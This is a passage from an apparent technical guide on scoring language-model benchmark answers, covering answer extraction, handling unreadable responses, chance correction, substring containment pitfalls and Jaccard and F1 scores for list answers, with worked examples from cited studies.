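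A scorer can also find the answer and still mark it wrong if the comparison is too strict. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:" and a letter, then compared pattern-based scores with those from a grader model whose marks matched people's 97.5% of the time. For Llama-3 8B, the pattern found an answer in 97.4% of MMLU responses, yet the score was 26.4 points below the grader's. Responses in which the pattern found no answer accounted for only 0.5 of those points, and the rest were lost when the scorer compared the extracted text with the reference. The pattern captures everything after "Final answer:", so "B) Canberra" would fail against "B". Such extra text probably explains much of the loss.

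A larger model isn't necessarily safer. The same scorer took 27.9 points from Qwen-3 32B on MMLU and only 3.1 from Qwen-3 4B.

It therefore makes sense to check an extractor by hand on each model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) did so on 100 responses per model and found at least 98% of extractions correct, including cases where the model refused and the extractor returned nothing. A sample of 100 can expose a badly broken pattern, but 98 correct out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 93%. Wang and colleagues' string matching was much less accurate on survey responses, identifying the chosen option only 55% of the time, while a classifier they trained on about 1,000 labelled responses reached 99%.

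### Forcing a format

A stricter prompt makes the answer easier to find, but it can make the model worse at answering. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared four ways of getting an answer and averaged the results over the models they tested.

| Test | Any format | Free text ending in "Final answer: X" | Only "Final answer: X" | Most probable candidate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 75.0% | 76.2% | 74.4% | 46.3% |
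| MMLU | 60.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% | 39.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.6% | 44.3% | 38.0% | 21.1% |
| GPQA | 28.8% | 31.8% | 32.3% | 25.9% |

The strict format lowers accuracy only slightly on most of these tests, but by 6 points on MMLU-Pro, where models benefit from reasoning in writing before they choose. Accuracy drops much further, from 73.6% to 43.1%, on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with free-form answers. Probability-based scoring gave the lowest result on every multiple-choice test. These models saw no solved examples, unlike those in Hugging Face's comparison, which may have widened the gap.

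Letting the model reason freely and then asking for a closing line with its answer seems the best compromise, although some models don't follow the instruction. On MMLU, under 3% of responses were unreadable for most of the models above 3 billion parameters, compared with 21.8% for Llama-3 3B and 94.1% for EuroLLM 1.7B.

Software can guarantee the format by blocking every token except the permitted letters. If it does this at the first token and picks the most probable letter, the result is the same as comparing the four letter probabilities. Every response is then readable, but the software records a letter even when the model would otherwise have refused or started with "Sure". Letting the model reason first and blocking other tokens only in the final answer avoids part of this problem.

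### What to do with an unreadable answer

Benchmark makers treat unreadable answers in at least four ways. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics, counts them as wrong but reports them separately from other wrong answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) drops them, which hardly matters because a language model and a set of patterns together found a valid answer in 101,977 of 102,048 responses. *Promptception* (2025) passes them to GPT-4o mini and marks any that are still unreadable as wrong. *ABCD* replaces each one with an answer picked at random.

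*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) also drops unreadable answers, on the grounds that they reflect faults in the model and not in the extractor. That seems to be a reason to mark them wrong instead. Almost half of the unreadable responses gave several contradictory answers, so in those cases the model hadn't answered the question.

The choice can change an individual model's score substantially. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 137 questions about English, some of them multiple choice with four options. Pattern matching failed on 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers and 40 of Qwen3-1.7B's, so a fallback grader scored those. The table shows the score under each treatment, calculated from the paper's counts.

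| Treatment of unreadable answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-1.7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 95/137 = 69.3% | 52/137 = 38.0% | 31.4 points |
| Pick at random (expected score) | 103.5/137 = 75.5% | 62/137 = 45.3% | 30.3 points |
| Drop | 95/103 = 92.2% | 52/97 = 53.6% | 38.6 points |
| Send to fallback grader | 129/137 = 94.2% | 67/137 = 48.9% | 45.3 points |

The grader accepted all 34 of Claude's unreadable answers and 15 of Qwen's 40, so counting unreadable answers as wrong is clearly unfair to Claude here. The fallback prompt asked whether the response indicated the correct letter, which may make a grader more lenient than asking it to extract the choice without seeing the reference. But leniency alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two models.

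Dropping unreadable answers means assuming that the model is right as often on them as on the rest. If r of n answers are right and u are unreadable, the score after dropping is r/(n − u). For Qwen, this means assuming that about 21 of the 40 unreadable answers were right, but the grader found 15.

The assumption is especially doubtful when hard questions produce more unreadable responses. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that OLMo-3 32B gave no unreadable responses on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but that 51.1% of its responses were unreadable on GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. They limited responses to 2,048 tokens, so the model may often have been cut off before giving its answer. Dropping the unreadable responses would base the score mainly on questions that were easier for the model.

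When no fallback grader is available, a benchmark can report accuracy as a range from r/n to (r + u)/n, where r is the number of readable answers that are correct, u is the number of unreadable answers, and n is the total number of answers. The range is 69.3% to 94.2% for Claude and 38.0% to 67.2% for Qwen. These ranges don't overlap, so Claude is ahead whatever the unreadable answers were. Lelièvre and colleagues never had to use the fallback for 90% of the models they tested in English.

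### Correcting for guessing

A model that guesses scores close to 0% on free-text questions, but 25% on four-option questions and 50% on yes/no questions. This score is the chance level c, which equals 1/k when the model picks at random among k options.

The usual correction assumes that the model knows the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = p + (1 − p)c, and solving for p gives

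p = (a − c)/(1 − c).

The corrected score is 0 for chance-level accuracy and 1 for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40 with two options, (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60 with four, and 0.67 with ten.

The assumption about guessing is crude. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and can rule out two options on every other question. It guesses right on half of those questions and scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. The correction gives 0.60, although the model knows only 40% of the answers. The corrected score is therefore better read as a position between chance and perfect accuracy than as the share of answers known.

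Correcting for chance makes it easier to see when a score is barely better than guessing. GPT-NeoX-20B's 26.2% under the original MMLU code becomes 0.02, while LLaMA-65B's 63.6% becomes 0.51. Under the old Harness, the same two models get 0.11 and 0.32. A model that guesses at random can also do well by luck on a short test. With 100 four-option questions, it will get 33 or more right between 4% and 5% of the time.

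Correcting for guessing can't change the order of the models on a single test where every question has the same number of options, but it can when a benchmark averages several tests. Suppose model X scores 80% on yes/no questions and 40% on ten-option questions, while model Y scores 70% and 52%. Y has the higher average, 61% to 60%. After correction, X leads by 0.47 to 0.43, because a point on the yes/no test now counts for almost twice as much as a point on the ten-option test.

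Scores well below chance usually mean that the scorer can't extract the answers. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer medical questions with ranked lists. It kept writing lists when given multiple-choice questions, and it scored 10.7% because the scorer could not extract a choice. Guessing would have scored roughly 17% on that mix of tests. When they asked the same model for lists, a grader found the right answer in 48.9% of them. The smallest model in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study shows the same effect. The pattern-based scorer could not extract an answer from 97.6% of its responses, which lowered its MMLU score by 22.7 points, nearly the whole score expected from guessing.

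Using chance level as the baseline also assumes that all answers are equally common. If 80 of 100 yes/no questions have the reference "yes", a program that always answers "yes" scores 80% without reading the questions. Correcting for chance with c = 0.50 would still give that program 0.60.

Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the accuracy on questions whose reference is "yes" and the accuracy on questions whose reference is "no". The next table compares the always-yes program with a coin toss and with a model that correctly answers 68 of the 80 "yes" questions and 12 of the 20 "no" questions. The last column is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", one of the measures BioASQ uses.

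| Respondent | Accuracy | Accuracy on "yes" | Accuracy on "no" | Balanced accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 80% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Coin toss (expected counts) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Model | 80% | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy distinguishes the model from the always-yes program, which plain accuracy can't do. Its chance level is 50% however the references are split, so the correction works again and gives the model 0.45. However, balanced accuracy is noisier when one answer is rare. Here a single "no" question moves it by 2.5 points, and a single "yes" question by about 0.6.

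Multiple-choice tests can also reward a model for favoring one answer. If C were correct on 40 of 100 questions, a model that always chose C would score 40%. Test makers can prevent this by spreading the correct answers evenly over the letters, as Lelièvre and colleagues did. Yes/no questions are harder to balance once written, because changing the correct answer means rewriting the question.

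## Substring containment

Substring containment scores a response 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere in it and 0 otherwise, usually after the same normalisation as for exact match. The response "The largest ice sheet today is in the Antarctic." therefore scores 1 against the reference answer "Antarctic", although it fails exact match.

With the same normalisation, every response that passes exact match also passes containment, so containment never gives a lower score. It can give a much higher one when models answer in sentences. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026), a study of adding facts to a model's memory, put the correct fact in the prompt and scored 50 responses from an unmodified model. Exact match accepted 2, a test of whether the response began with the reference accepted 5, and containment with a check for word boundaries accepted 49. In one case, the reference was 1380 and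 the model wrote "In 1380."

Most of those 49 responses are probably right, because the model had the fact in its prompt. But containment only checks that the reference string is present, so a response would match even if it said the reference was wrong.

### Variants of the rule

Scorers differ in what they count as an appearance and in how they treat several references.

| Variant | What must hold | Example it accepts |
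|---|---|---|
| Characters | The reference's characters appear in a row | "13805" for "1380" |
| Whole words | The reference's words appear in a row, with a word boundary at each end | "In 1380." for "1380" |
| Two-way | The reference is inside the response, or the response is inside the reference | "1960" for "July 4, 1960" |
| Any reference | At least one reference appears | "Leo Messi" when the references are "Lionel Messi" and "Leo Messi" |
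| All references | Every reference appears | "Mandela and de Klerk" when the references are "Mandela" and "de Klerk" |

The last two variants suit different questions. If the references are aliases, a response needs to contain only one, and requiring all of them would reject almost every right answer. If they are separate facts that the question asks for, a response with only one of them is incomplete. Requiring all of them can also work for scoring lists, although it does not penalize wrong extra items.

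*Beyond Math and Code* (2026), a study of training models to answer factual questions, uses two-way containment on four question sets. A response passes if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. This accepts correct responses that are less detailed than the reference, but it also accepts fragments, such as "July" for "July 4, 1960". An empty response would pass too, because every string contains the empty string, so the paper uses a separate rule to score empty responses 0.

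Normalisation can also reduce the reference to an empty string, as with the band name The The. Even one-way containment then accepts any response to the question.

### Short references inside longer strings

Substring matching is least reliable when the reference is short. The reference "5" appears in "15" and "2015", and "no" appears in "know", "noon" and "another". On a yes/no question whose reference is "no", the response "I don't know" scores 1. "Yes, it opens at noon" contains both "yes" and "no", so it scores 1 whichever answer is right. Fewer common words contain "yes" ("yesterday" and "eyes" do), so these errors mostly raise scores on questions whose answer is "no".

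Whole-word matching removes all of these errors, but it still fails on "Yes, and there is no entry fee", which contains both "yes" and "no" as whole words. It also fails when the reference is one word of a longer name. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), a study of attacks that make models give false answers, includes the question "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" The reference is "York", so the wrong answer "New York" would be marked correct.

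That kind of error may be rare in practice. A hand check of 200 of the same study's containment marks found no errors, so the true error rate is probably below about 1.5%. The models followed an instruction to give short answers, and a wrong answer was usually a completely different name, such as "Birmingham". But short answers are also the easiest case for exact match, because they contain few extra words.

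Whole-word matching also depends on where the software puts word boundaries. Many search patterns treat punctuation as a boundary, so they find "5" in "2.5" and "-5". The SQuAD script deletes punctuation first, which turns "2.5" into "25". A search for "5" then correctly finds no match, but a search for "25" wrongly finds one.

Deleting punctuation can turn a distinctive reference answer into a common word. The SQuAD script turns "O(n)", a running time that grows in proportion to the size of the input, into "on". Whole-word containment then accepts "O(n log n)", a different running time, because it becomes "on log n". It also accepts "It depends on the input". A character search accepts even "constant time", because "constant" contains the letters "on".

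Requiring whole-word matches also causes some false negatives. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied how models change their answers when a user questions them. One model, Llama-3-8B, ran past the end of its answer and printed the next speaker's label with no space in between. "Paris" might come out as "Parisassistant", which a whole-word search for "Paris" would miss. Cutting the text at the label changed 9–19% of the marks for this model's second-turn answers.

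### Mentioning the reference without choosing it

Tran chose whole-word containment in either direction as the main scorer and registered that choice before generating any responses for the two confirmatory experiments. The rule's main weakness, as the paper notes, is that it credits responses that name the right answer but reject it. If the reference is "Edward Hopper", the response "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" scores 1.

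Substring containment can hide a large difference between two prompts. Tran took 139 questions that Mistral-7B had answered wrongly twice, then told the model the correct answer, either as a plain statement or as a note that a search had supposedly retrieved. By containment, 72% of the new answers were correct after the plain statement and 71% after the note. A language model that read the full responses judged 55% correct after the plain statement and 25% after the note.

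Mistral often repeated the user's suggestion inside a longer sentence, sometimes to disagree with it. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B usually just copied it as their answer, so containment was less likely to inflate their scores. Tran's broader finding still holds after the correction, because asking Mistral again fixed only 1% of its errors. But containment is a poor measure of effect size when the prompt contains the reference.

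The same problem affects ordinary questions that name the possible answers. Suppose the question is "Which planet is larger, Mars or Venus?" and the reference is "Venus". The wrong response "Mars is larger than Venus" and the right response "Venus is larger than Mars" both contain the reference. If models answer such a question in full sentences, nearly all of them will score 1, whether or not their answers are correct.

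A model can also score by offering several answers at once. "It's either Sydney or Canberra" scores 1 when the question asks for the capital of Australia. If a question has N equally plausible answers and a response names k of them at random, it gets credit with probability k/N. A model that doesn't know which US state is the answer has a 2% chance of scoring if it names one state, 20% if it names ten and 100% if it names all fifty.

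A negation check searches for words such as "not" near the reference, to catch responses that mention a name only to reject it. Tran used such a search pattern to screen the models other than Mistral. Rejecting a response only when "not" comes directly before the reference catches the Rockwell example but misses "It wasn't painted by Edward Hopper". Searching three words back catches both, but also rejects "It was not Rockwell but Edward Hopper", a correct answer. No search distance handles both Hopper sentences correctly, because the negation is equally far from the name in each. The check also can't catch the Mars and Venus or Sydney and Canberra examples, which contain no negation.

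### Long responses and length limits

A longer response is more likely to contain a short reference by chance. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for tests of AI agents. For substring matching, the checklist includes handling negation, preventing agents from passing by listing every possible answer and avoiding references that are easy to guess.

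One example is τ-bench, in which agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. The scorer compares the final state of a database with the correct one and, for some tasks, searches the agent's replies for a required string, which can be as short as "4". A program that outputs all the data passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

Most of that score, though, comes from tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing, rather than from containment. Some customers ask for things the agent should refuse, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent passes those tasks if the database stays the same. A program that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, so printing the data adds only 2 points on airline and 3.6 on retail.

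A length limit stops a model from earning credit by copying out the whole passage. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) accept a response that contains the reference only if the response has at most 5n or n + 15 tokens, whichever is larger, where n is the number of tokens (roughly words) in the reference. The limit is 16 tokens for a one-token reference, 20 for four tokens and 50 for ten.

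A response that fails this test can still pass if its word-overlap F1 is at least 0.8. Overlong responses still fail, because a response with more than 5n tokens has an F1 below 2n/(5n + n), or 1/3, even if it contains the whole reference. But some short wrong answers pass. For example, "P is equal to NP" has an F1 of 0.91 against the reference "P is not equal to NP".

The next table shows a plain character search with each repair added separately. The length limit comes from Alves and Vermeersch, and the negation check rejects a reference that directly follows "not". None of the responses in the table deserves full credit.

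| Reference | Response | Whole words | Length limit | Negation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | I don't know | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 | 15 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| York | New York | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Edward Hopper | Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Canberra | Sydney or Canberra | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Venus | Mars is larger than Venus | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
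| Canberra | A 300-word article about Australian cities | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

All three together would still accept three of the seven. A length limit also rejects a right answer if the model follows it with a long explanation, unless the scorer can separate the two.

### Searching only the final answer

A marked field for the final answer separates it from the explanation. Alves and Vermeersch have the model fill in two fields, "answer" and "detailed_answer", and grade only the first, so the model can still explain itself without affecting the score. *Beyond Math and Code* similarly asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate blocks.

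Only this repair handles the Mars and Venus example. A model that answers that Mars is larger will put "Mars" in the field and leave the comparison with Venus outside it. The repair also handles the example of the rejected painter, as long as the model keeps the rejection out of the field.

However, containment still accepts "New York" or "Sydney or Canberra" in the field. Exact match on the field would reject both, but it would also reject "In 1380." The better choice depends on how closely the models follow the format. If a sample shows that the fields nearly always hold bare answers, exact match will reject few correct answers while catching these remaining errors. Exact match is clearly better for yes/no questions, because the field should hold only one word.

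Software that forces a model to use the fields doesn't guarantee that the model completes them. In Alves and Vermeersch's study, 1.9% of responses stopped before the end of a field. Alves and Vermeersch closed these fields automatically and graded whatever they held, so an empty field counted as wrong.

### Right answers that containment still rejects

Substring containment tolerates extra words around the reference answer, but it fails when a correct answer is worded differently. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) tried it on short-answer exam questions from Tel Aviv University, such as those asking for a running time. Exact match worked badly, and so did containment in either direction, because equivalent answers such as "O(n)" and "linear time" don't contain each other. A separate prompt had already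 asked each model for its final answer, so extraction wasn't the problem. Gabay and colleagues graded half of these responses by hand, which gave GPT-4o a score of 46.67% and Claude 3.5 a score of 49.33%.

Containment can also fail when an answer has all the right words, because the words must appear in an unbroken run. "Barack Hussein Obama" doesn't contain "Barack Obama", although their word-overlap F1 is 0.8. Dates written in a different order fail for the same reason. Numbers written as words fail too, since "twenty" doesn't contain "20".

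More references, such as aliases of the answer, help with containment as they do with exact match. Most of Alves and Vermeersch's test questions came from SQuAD, where each had 1.7 distinct references on average. Their scorer marked 81% of the answers right with all the references and 74% with only one.

These false negatives affected one of Tran's results. Tran had decided in advance that a follow-up message containing no answer would count as effective if it fixed at least 15% of a model's repeated errors. For Llama-3-8B, one such message fixed 15 of 160 errors by containment, or 9.4%. Labels from language models that read the responses gave 24 of 160, or exactly 15%. But according to the same labels, 9 of those 24 answers had been right from the start, and containment had missed them.

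### One set of answers, three scores

Kate, Rizk and colleagues at IBM (2025) compared exact match, containment and a language-model grader on the same answers in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* They gave 15 models 1,298 questions about data returned by online services, such as hotel listings and company filings. The data came as JSON, a format of nested fields and values, and averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters depending on the service. The models either answered directly or wrote a Python program to extract the answer.

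Their exact match ignores differences in case, white space, list order, duplicates and rounding. Their "contains" score accepts a response if it passes exact match or includes the reference. The score checks both because a response can pass this loose exact match without including the reference. For example, "Rome, Paris" matches "Paris, Rome" when order doesn't matter, but neither string contains the other. The grader, Llama-3.3-70B, was given the reference and the response but not the question.

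Exact match was the strictest of the three and the grader was often the most lenient. Kate and colleagues warn that the grader has a high false-positive rate, so its higher scores may not be more accurate. Even with the grader, every model scored well below 90%. Exact match and containment differed mainly when models wrote the answer directly, because the models tended to add text that a program would not have printed.

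Some models added a lot of text to their answers. On about 500 questions, the reference answers averaged 6 characters and the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B averaged 1,044, although the prompt asked for the answer alone. One response correctly began with "20", the number of available hotel rooms, and then gave several paragraphs of reasoning. Exact match scores that response 0, while containment scores it 1.

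Formatting probably also explains some odd exact-match scores. On the 580 questions that only require looking up a value, Granite-3.3-8B scored 85.7% when answering directly, while the much larger GPT-oss-120B scored 30.9%. GPT-oss-120B scored 78.3% on the same questions when it wrote a program, so it could evidently find most of the values.

However, containment can give too much credit on this task. Some responses copied parts of the data they were given, and a copied passage can happen to include a short reference answer, such as a price or a room count. Kate and colleagues therefore treat their containment score as an upper limit on what string comparison could credit. The extra text can also be a fault, since a second program that needs only the number 20 as input may not be able to use a page of reasoning that starts with 20.

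One paper used exact match for most comparisons but switched to containment for step-by-step reasoning, since the reasoning text would have made exact match fail. Reporting both scores seems wise when answers are long. Responses that pass only containment include right answers with extra text and wrong answers that mention the reference. Reading a sample shows which is more common.

### Different tests under the same name

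Some tools report substring containment under another name. *Answer Evaluation* (2026), the documentation for a question-answering evaluation script, defines "Exact Match (EM)" as a containment test, which checks whether the normalised reference appears in the generated answer. In NVIDIA's evaluation tool, `exact_match` compares whole normalised strings and `fuzzy_match` tests for containment.

"Fuzzy match" has other meanings too. In *EffGen* it refers to the two-edit tolerance, while Future AGI's *Fuzzy Match*, a documentation page for commercial evaluation software, describes a similarity score from an evaluator model.

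The term "match" is ambiguous on its own. In UK AISI's Inspect, the `match` scorer checks by default whether the response ends with the reference. The `includes` scorer checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the response, and `exact` checks whether the whole response equals a reference after normalisation.

The table shows what several of these tests do with the response "Canberra is the capital" when the reference is "Canberra".

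| Software | Name of the test | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | `exact_match` | Whole strings are equal | 0 |
| *Answer Evaluation* | Exact Match (EM) | Reference appears in the response | 1 |
| NVIDIA | `fuzzy_match` | Reference appears in the response | 1 |
| *EffGen* | Fuzzy matching | Strings differ by at most two edits | 0 |
| UK AISI's Inspect | `match` (default) | Response ends with the reference | 0 |
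| UK AISI's Inspect | `includes` | Reference appears in the response | 1 |

Two published "exact match" scores may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model and questions. The 50 responses in *Writability and the Pathway* would score 4% under the usual definition and about 98% under the one in *Answer Evaluation*.

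## Jaccard and F1 on list answers

The leaflet in the museum example lists audio guides in English, French, German and Polish. Exact match on the whole list gives 0 both to an answer that names three of those languages and to one that names none. Jaccard and F1 give partial credit to the answer that names three.

Before counting, the scorer needs a rule for deciding when two items match, so that "Polish" and "the Polish language" count as the same item.

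### The formulas

Suppose an answer has m distinct items, the reference has n, and s items appear in both.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | s/m | Share of the answer's items that are right |
| Recall | s/n | Share of the reference items that the answer contains |
| Set F1 | 2s/(m + n) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Jaccard score | s/(m + n − s) | Shared items as a share of all distinct items in either list |
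| Exact-set accuracy | 1 if s = m = n, otherwise 0 | Whether the answer has every reference item and nothing else |

The Jaccard formula subtracts s because m + n counts each shared item twice. Set F1 uses the formula for word-overlap F1, with whole items in place of words.

The Jaccard score J and set F1, written F, depend on the same counts, so each determines the other. Rearranging F = 2s/(m + n) gives m + n = 2s/F. Putting that into the Jaccard formula gives

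J = s/(2s/F − s) = F/(2 − F).

In the other direction, F = 2J/(1 + J). If the lists share nothing, both scores are 0.

On a single question, J and F therefore always rank answers in the same order. J is lower than F except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. The gap is largest, about 0.17, when F is 0.59 and J is 0.41. A model with a Jaccard score of 0.60 on a question did as well as one with an F1 of 0.75.

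The conversion between F1 and Jaccard doesn't work for averages. A model with an F1 of 0.5 on each of two questions has an average Jaccard score of 0.33. A model with an F1 of 1 on one question and 0 on the other has the same average F1, but its average Jaccard score is 0.5. Readers therefore can't calculate an average Jaccard score from a published average F1 without the scores for each question, and the two averages can rank models differently.

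### Five answers to one question

The next table scores five answers to the audio-guide question.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | F1 | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four languages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Polish missing | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Spanish added | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Spanish in place of Polish | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
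| Twenty languages, including all four | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |

Replacing a correct item with a wrong one lowers the score more than only leaving out the correct item or only adding the wrong one, because it does both. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. Asked which teams Lionel Messi has played for, a model named three of the four reference teams but listed Spain's national team instead of Argentina's. That answer has an F1 of 0.75 and a Jaccard score of 0.60.

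The twenty-language answer has perfect recall, but a visitor would learn very little from it. Because the answer contains the whole reference, its Jaccard score equals its precision.

Some scorers use a more lenient measure, the overlap coefficient, which divides s by the length of the shorter list. It gives 1 to the answer without Polish, to the one with Spanish added, to the list of twenty languages, and even to "English" alone. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) compares facts that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 extracted from 536 papers with those that human reviewers recorded. It uses the overlap coefficient for free text such as citations, where a model might reasonably shorten a list of authors.

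For fields where reviewers could tick several boxes, Cinar and colleagues used the Jaccard score instead. GPT-5 scored 85.0% on free text and 66.0% on these multiple-choice fields. They warn against comparing such figures directly because the formulas differ. Some of the 19-point gap may exist because one score is more lenient than the other.

The result also depends on what counts as one item. In one of Cinar and colleagues' examples, the reference is "calibration; sensitivity analysis; validation" and the model leaves out sensitivity analysis. They split the text at semicolons, commas and vertical bars, so the Jaccard score is 2/3. Splitting at spaces would have made "sensitivity" and "analysis" separate items and lowered the score to 2/4.

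Pairs of facts raise the same problem. Anthropic's guide *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Mengting Li, 2026) uses a sample question that asks which films won the Palme d'Or in 2021, 2022 and 2023 and who directed each. If a model gets all three films right but one director wrong, F1 is 0.67 when each film and its director count as one item, but 0.83 when they count as two, because five of the six items are then right.

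### What one error costs

An error matters more in a short list. The table shows the Jaccard score, followed by F1, for an otherwise perfect answer.

| Items in the reference | One missing | One extra | One replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.33 / 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
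| 50 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.98 |

With n reference items, an answer's Jaccard score is (n − 1)/n if it omits one item, n/(n + 1) if it adds a wrong one and (n − 1)/(n + 1) if it replaces a correct item with a wrong one. Omitting an item lowers the score more than adding one, but the difference is negligible beyond about ten items.

Exact-set accuracy, by contrast, tends to fall as lists get longer, because there are more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model finds each reference item with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, and never adds a wrong one. Its expected recall is 95% for a list of any length, but it gets only 90% of two-item lists, 60% of ten-item lists and 8% of fifty-item lists exactly right. A fall in exact-set accuracy from one benchmark to another may therefore mean only that the lists are longer.

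### When a doubtful item is worth adding

Over-listing means adding doubtful items in the hope that some are right. Whether it pays depends on the score. Suppose a model has an answer with counts s, m and n, and considers one more item that has a probability q of being right. Adding it raises the expected F1 from 2s/(m + n) to 2(s + q)/(m + n + 1) if

q > s/(m + n) = F/2.

A similar calculation gives the thresholds for the other scores. The last column shows their values for the answer "English, French and German", where s and m are 3 and n is 4.

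| Score | Adding the item pays if q is above | For the three-language answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 0% |
| Jaccard | s/(m + n + 1) | 37.5% |
| F1 | F/2 | 43% |
| Precision | s/m | 100%, so never |

If the model assigns a 40% probability to Polish being the missing language, adding Polish raises its expected Jaccard score from 0.75 to 0.76 but lowers its expected F1 from 0.857 to 0.85. In most cases, though, the probability above which adding an item raises the expected score is so similar for Jaccard and F1 that the same choice is best under both.

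F1 discourages over-listing much less when the answer is poor. An answer with one right language out of four has an F1 of 0.25, and adding another item raises its expected score if that item has more than a one-in-eight chance of being right. Under exact-set accuracy, if the rest of the list is right and only one item is in doubt, including that item raises the expected score when it is more likely than not to belong.

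A model doesn't have access to s or n when it answers, but training can still reinforce habits that raise its score. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained models to answer medical questions with ranked lists, using one reward for having the right answer anywhere in the list and another that depended on its position. Wrong items at the end of a list lower neither reward. The model's lists averaged 2.4 items before training, 5.9 after training with the first reward and 17.0 with the second. But another position-based reward, which used a model to judge the items, produced lists averaging only 4.5 items, so the scoring formula wasn't the only influence on length.

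### What overlap doesn't measure

Overlap scores do not depend on order. "Polish, German, French, English" scores 1, which is right for a question about audio guide languages, but a shuffled list should not score 1 when the question asks for the four largest cities in order of size. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of web research questions, includes one that asks for botanists in the order in which their papers appear in a library. The benchmark scores the answer as a set, so a shuffled list of the right names gets full marks.

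When only one item is right, reciprocal rank is a simple way to account for order. It is 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 if it is missing. In Taveekitworachai and colleagues' tests, a model they trained on multiple-choice questions listed the right answer for 57.7% of questions, compared with 53.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But its mean reciprocal rank was lower, at 39.7% compared with Gemini's 46.4%, because its right answers tended to come further down the list.

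Counting duplicates can raise or lower a score. If only English is correct, the answer "English, English, English, Spanish" has a precision of 0.50 over distinct items and 0.75 over all entries. If a model gives the single correct diagnosis once and two wrong ones fifty times each, F1 is 0.50 over distinct items and 0.02 over all 101 entries.

The trained model in that comparison with Gemini produced such lists, averaging 142 entries, because it soon began repeating itself. MedGemma 4B, an open medical model, averaged 95 entries, and 483 when prompted to reason first. Removing duplicates gives a better measure of a model's knowledge, but it hides how unreadable the list is. Taveekitworachai and colleagues report the average list length separately, which reveals the problem.

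Every item also counts equally. Suppose a dish contains peanuts, milk, celery and mustard, and a model leaves one out of its list of allergens. The answer's Jaccard score is 0.75 whichever allergen is missing, although leaving out peanuts may be much more dangerous for the person asking. A benchmark can instead give the items weights and measure the share of the total weight that the answer includes. With a weight of 5 for peanuts and 1 for each of the others, leaving out celery gives a weighted recall of 7/8, and leaving out peanuts gives 3/8. Gupta and colleagues name equal weights as a limitation of their benchmark and suggest distinguishing core answers from peripheral ones. But someone has to choose the weights, and different choices can give quite different scores.

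A single overlap score doesn't show whether an answer left out correct items or added wrong ones. With six reference items, an answer that leaves out two and an answer that lists all six plus three wrong ones both have a Jaccard score of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. Precision and recall distinguish them, since the first answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, and the second has the reverse.

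### Select-all-that-apply questions

Multiple-choice questions with several correct options are convenient for testing these scores because the items are letters, which are easy to match. If only one option is correct and the model chooses only one, the Jaccard score equals ordinary accuracy. A right choice scores 1/1, and a wrong choice scores 0/2 because the two lists contain two different letters. F1 is also 1 or 0 in these cases.

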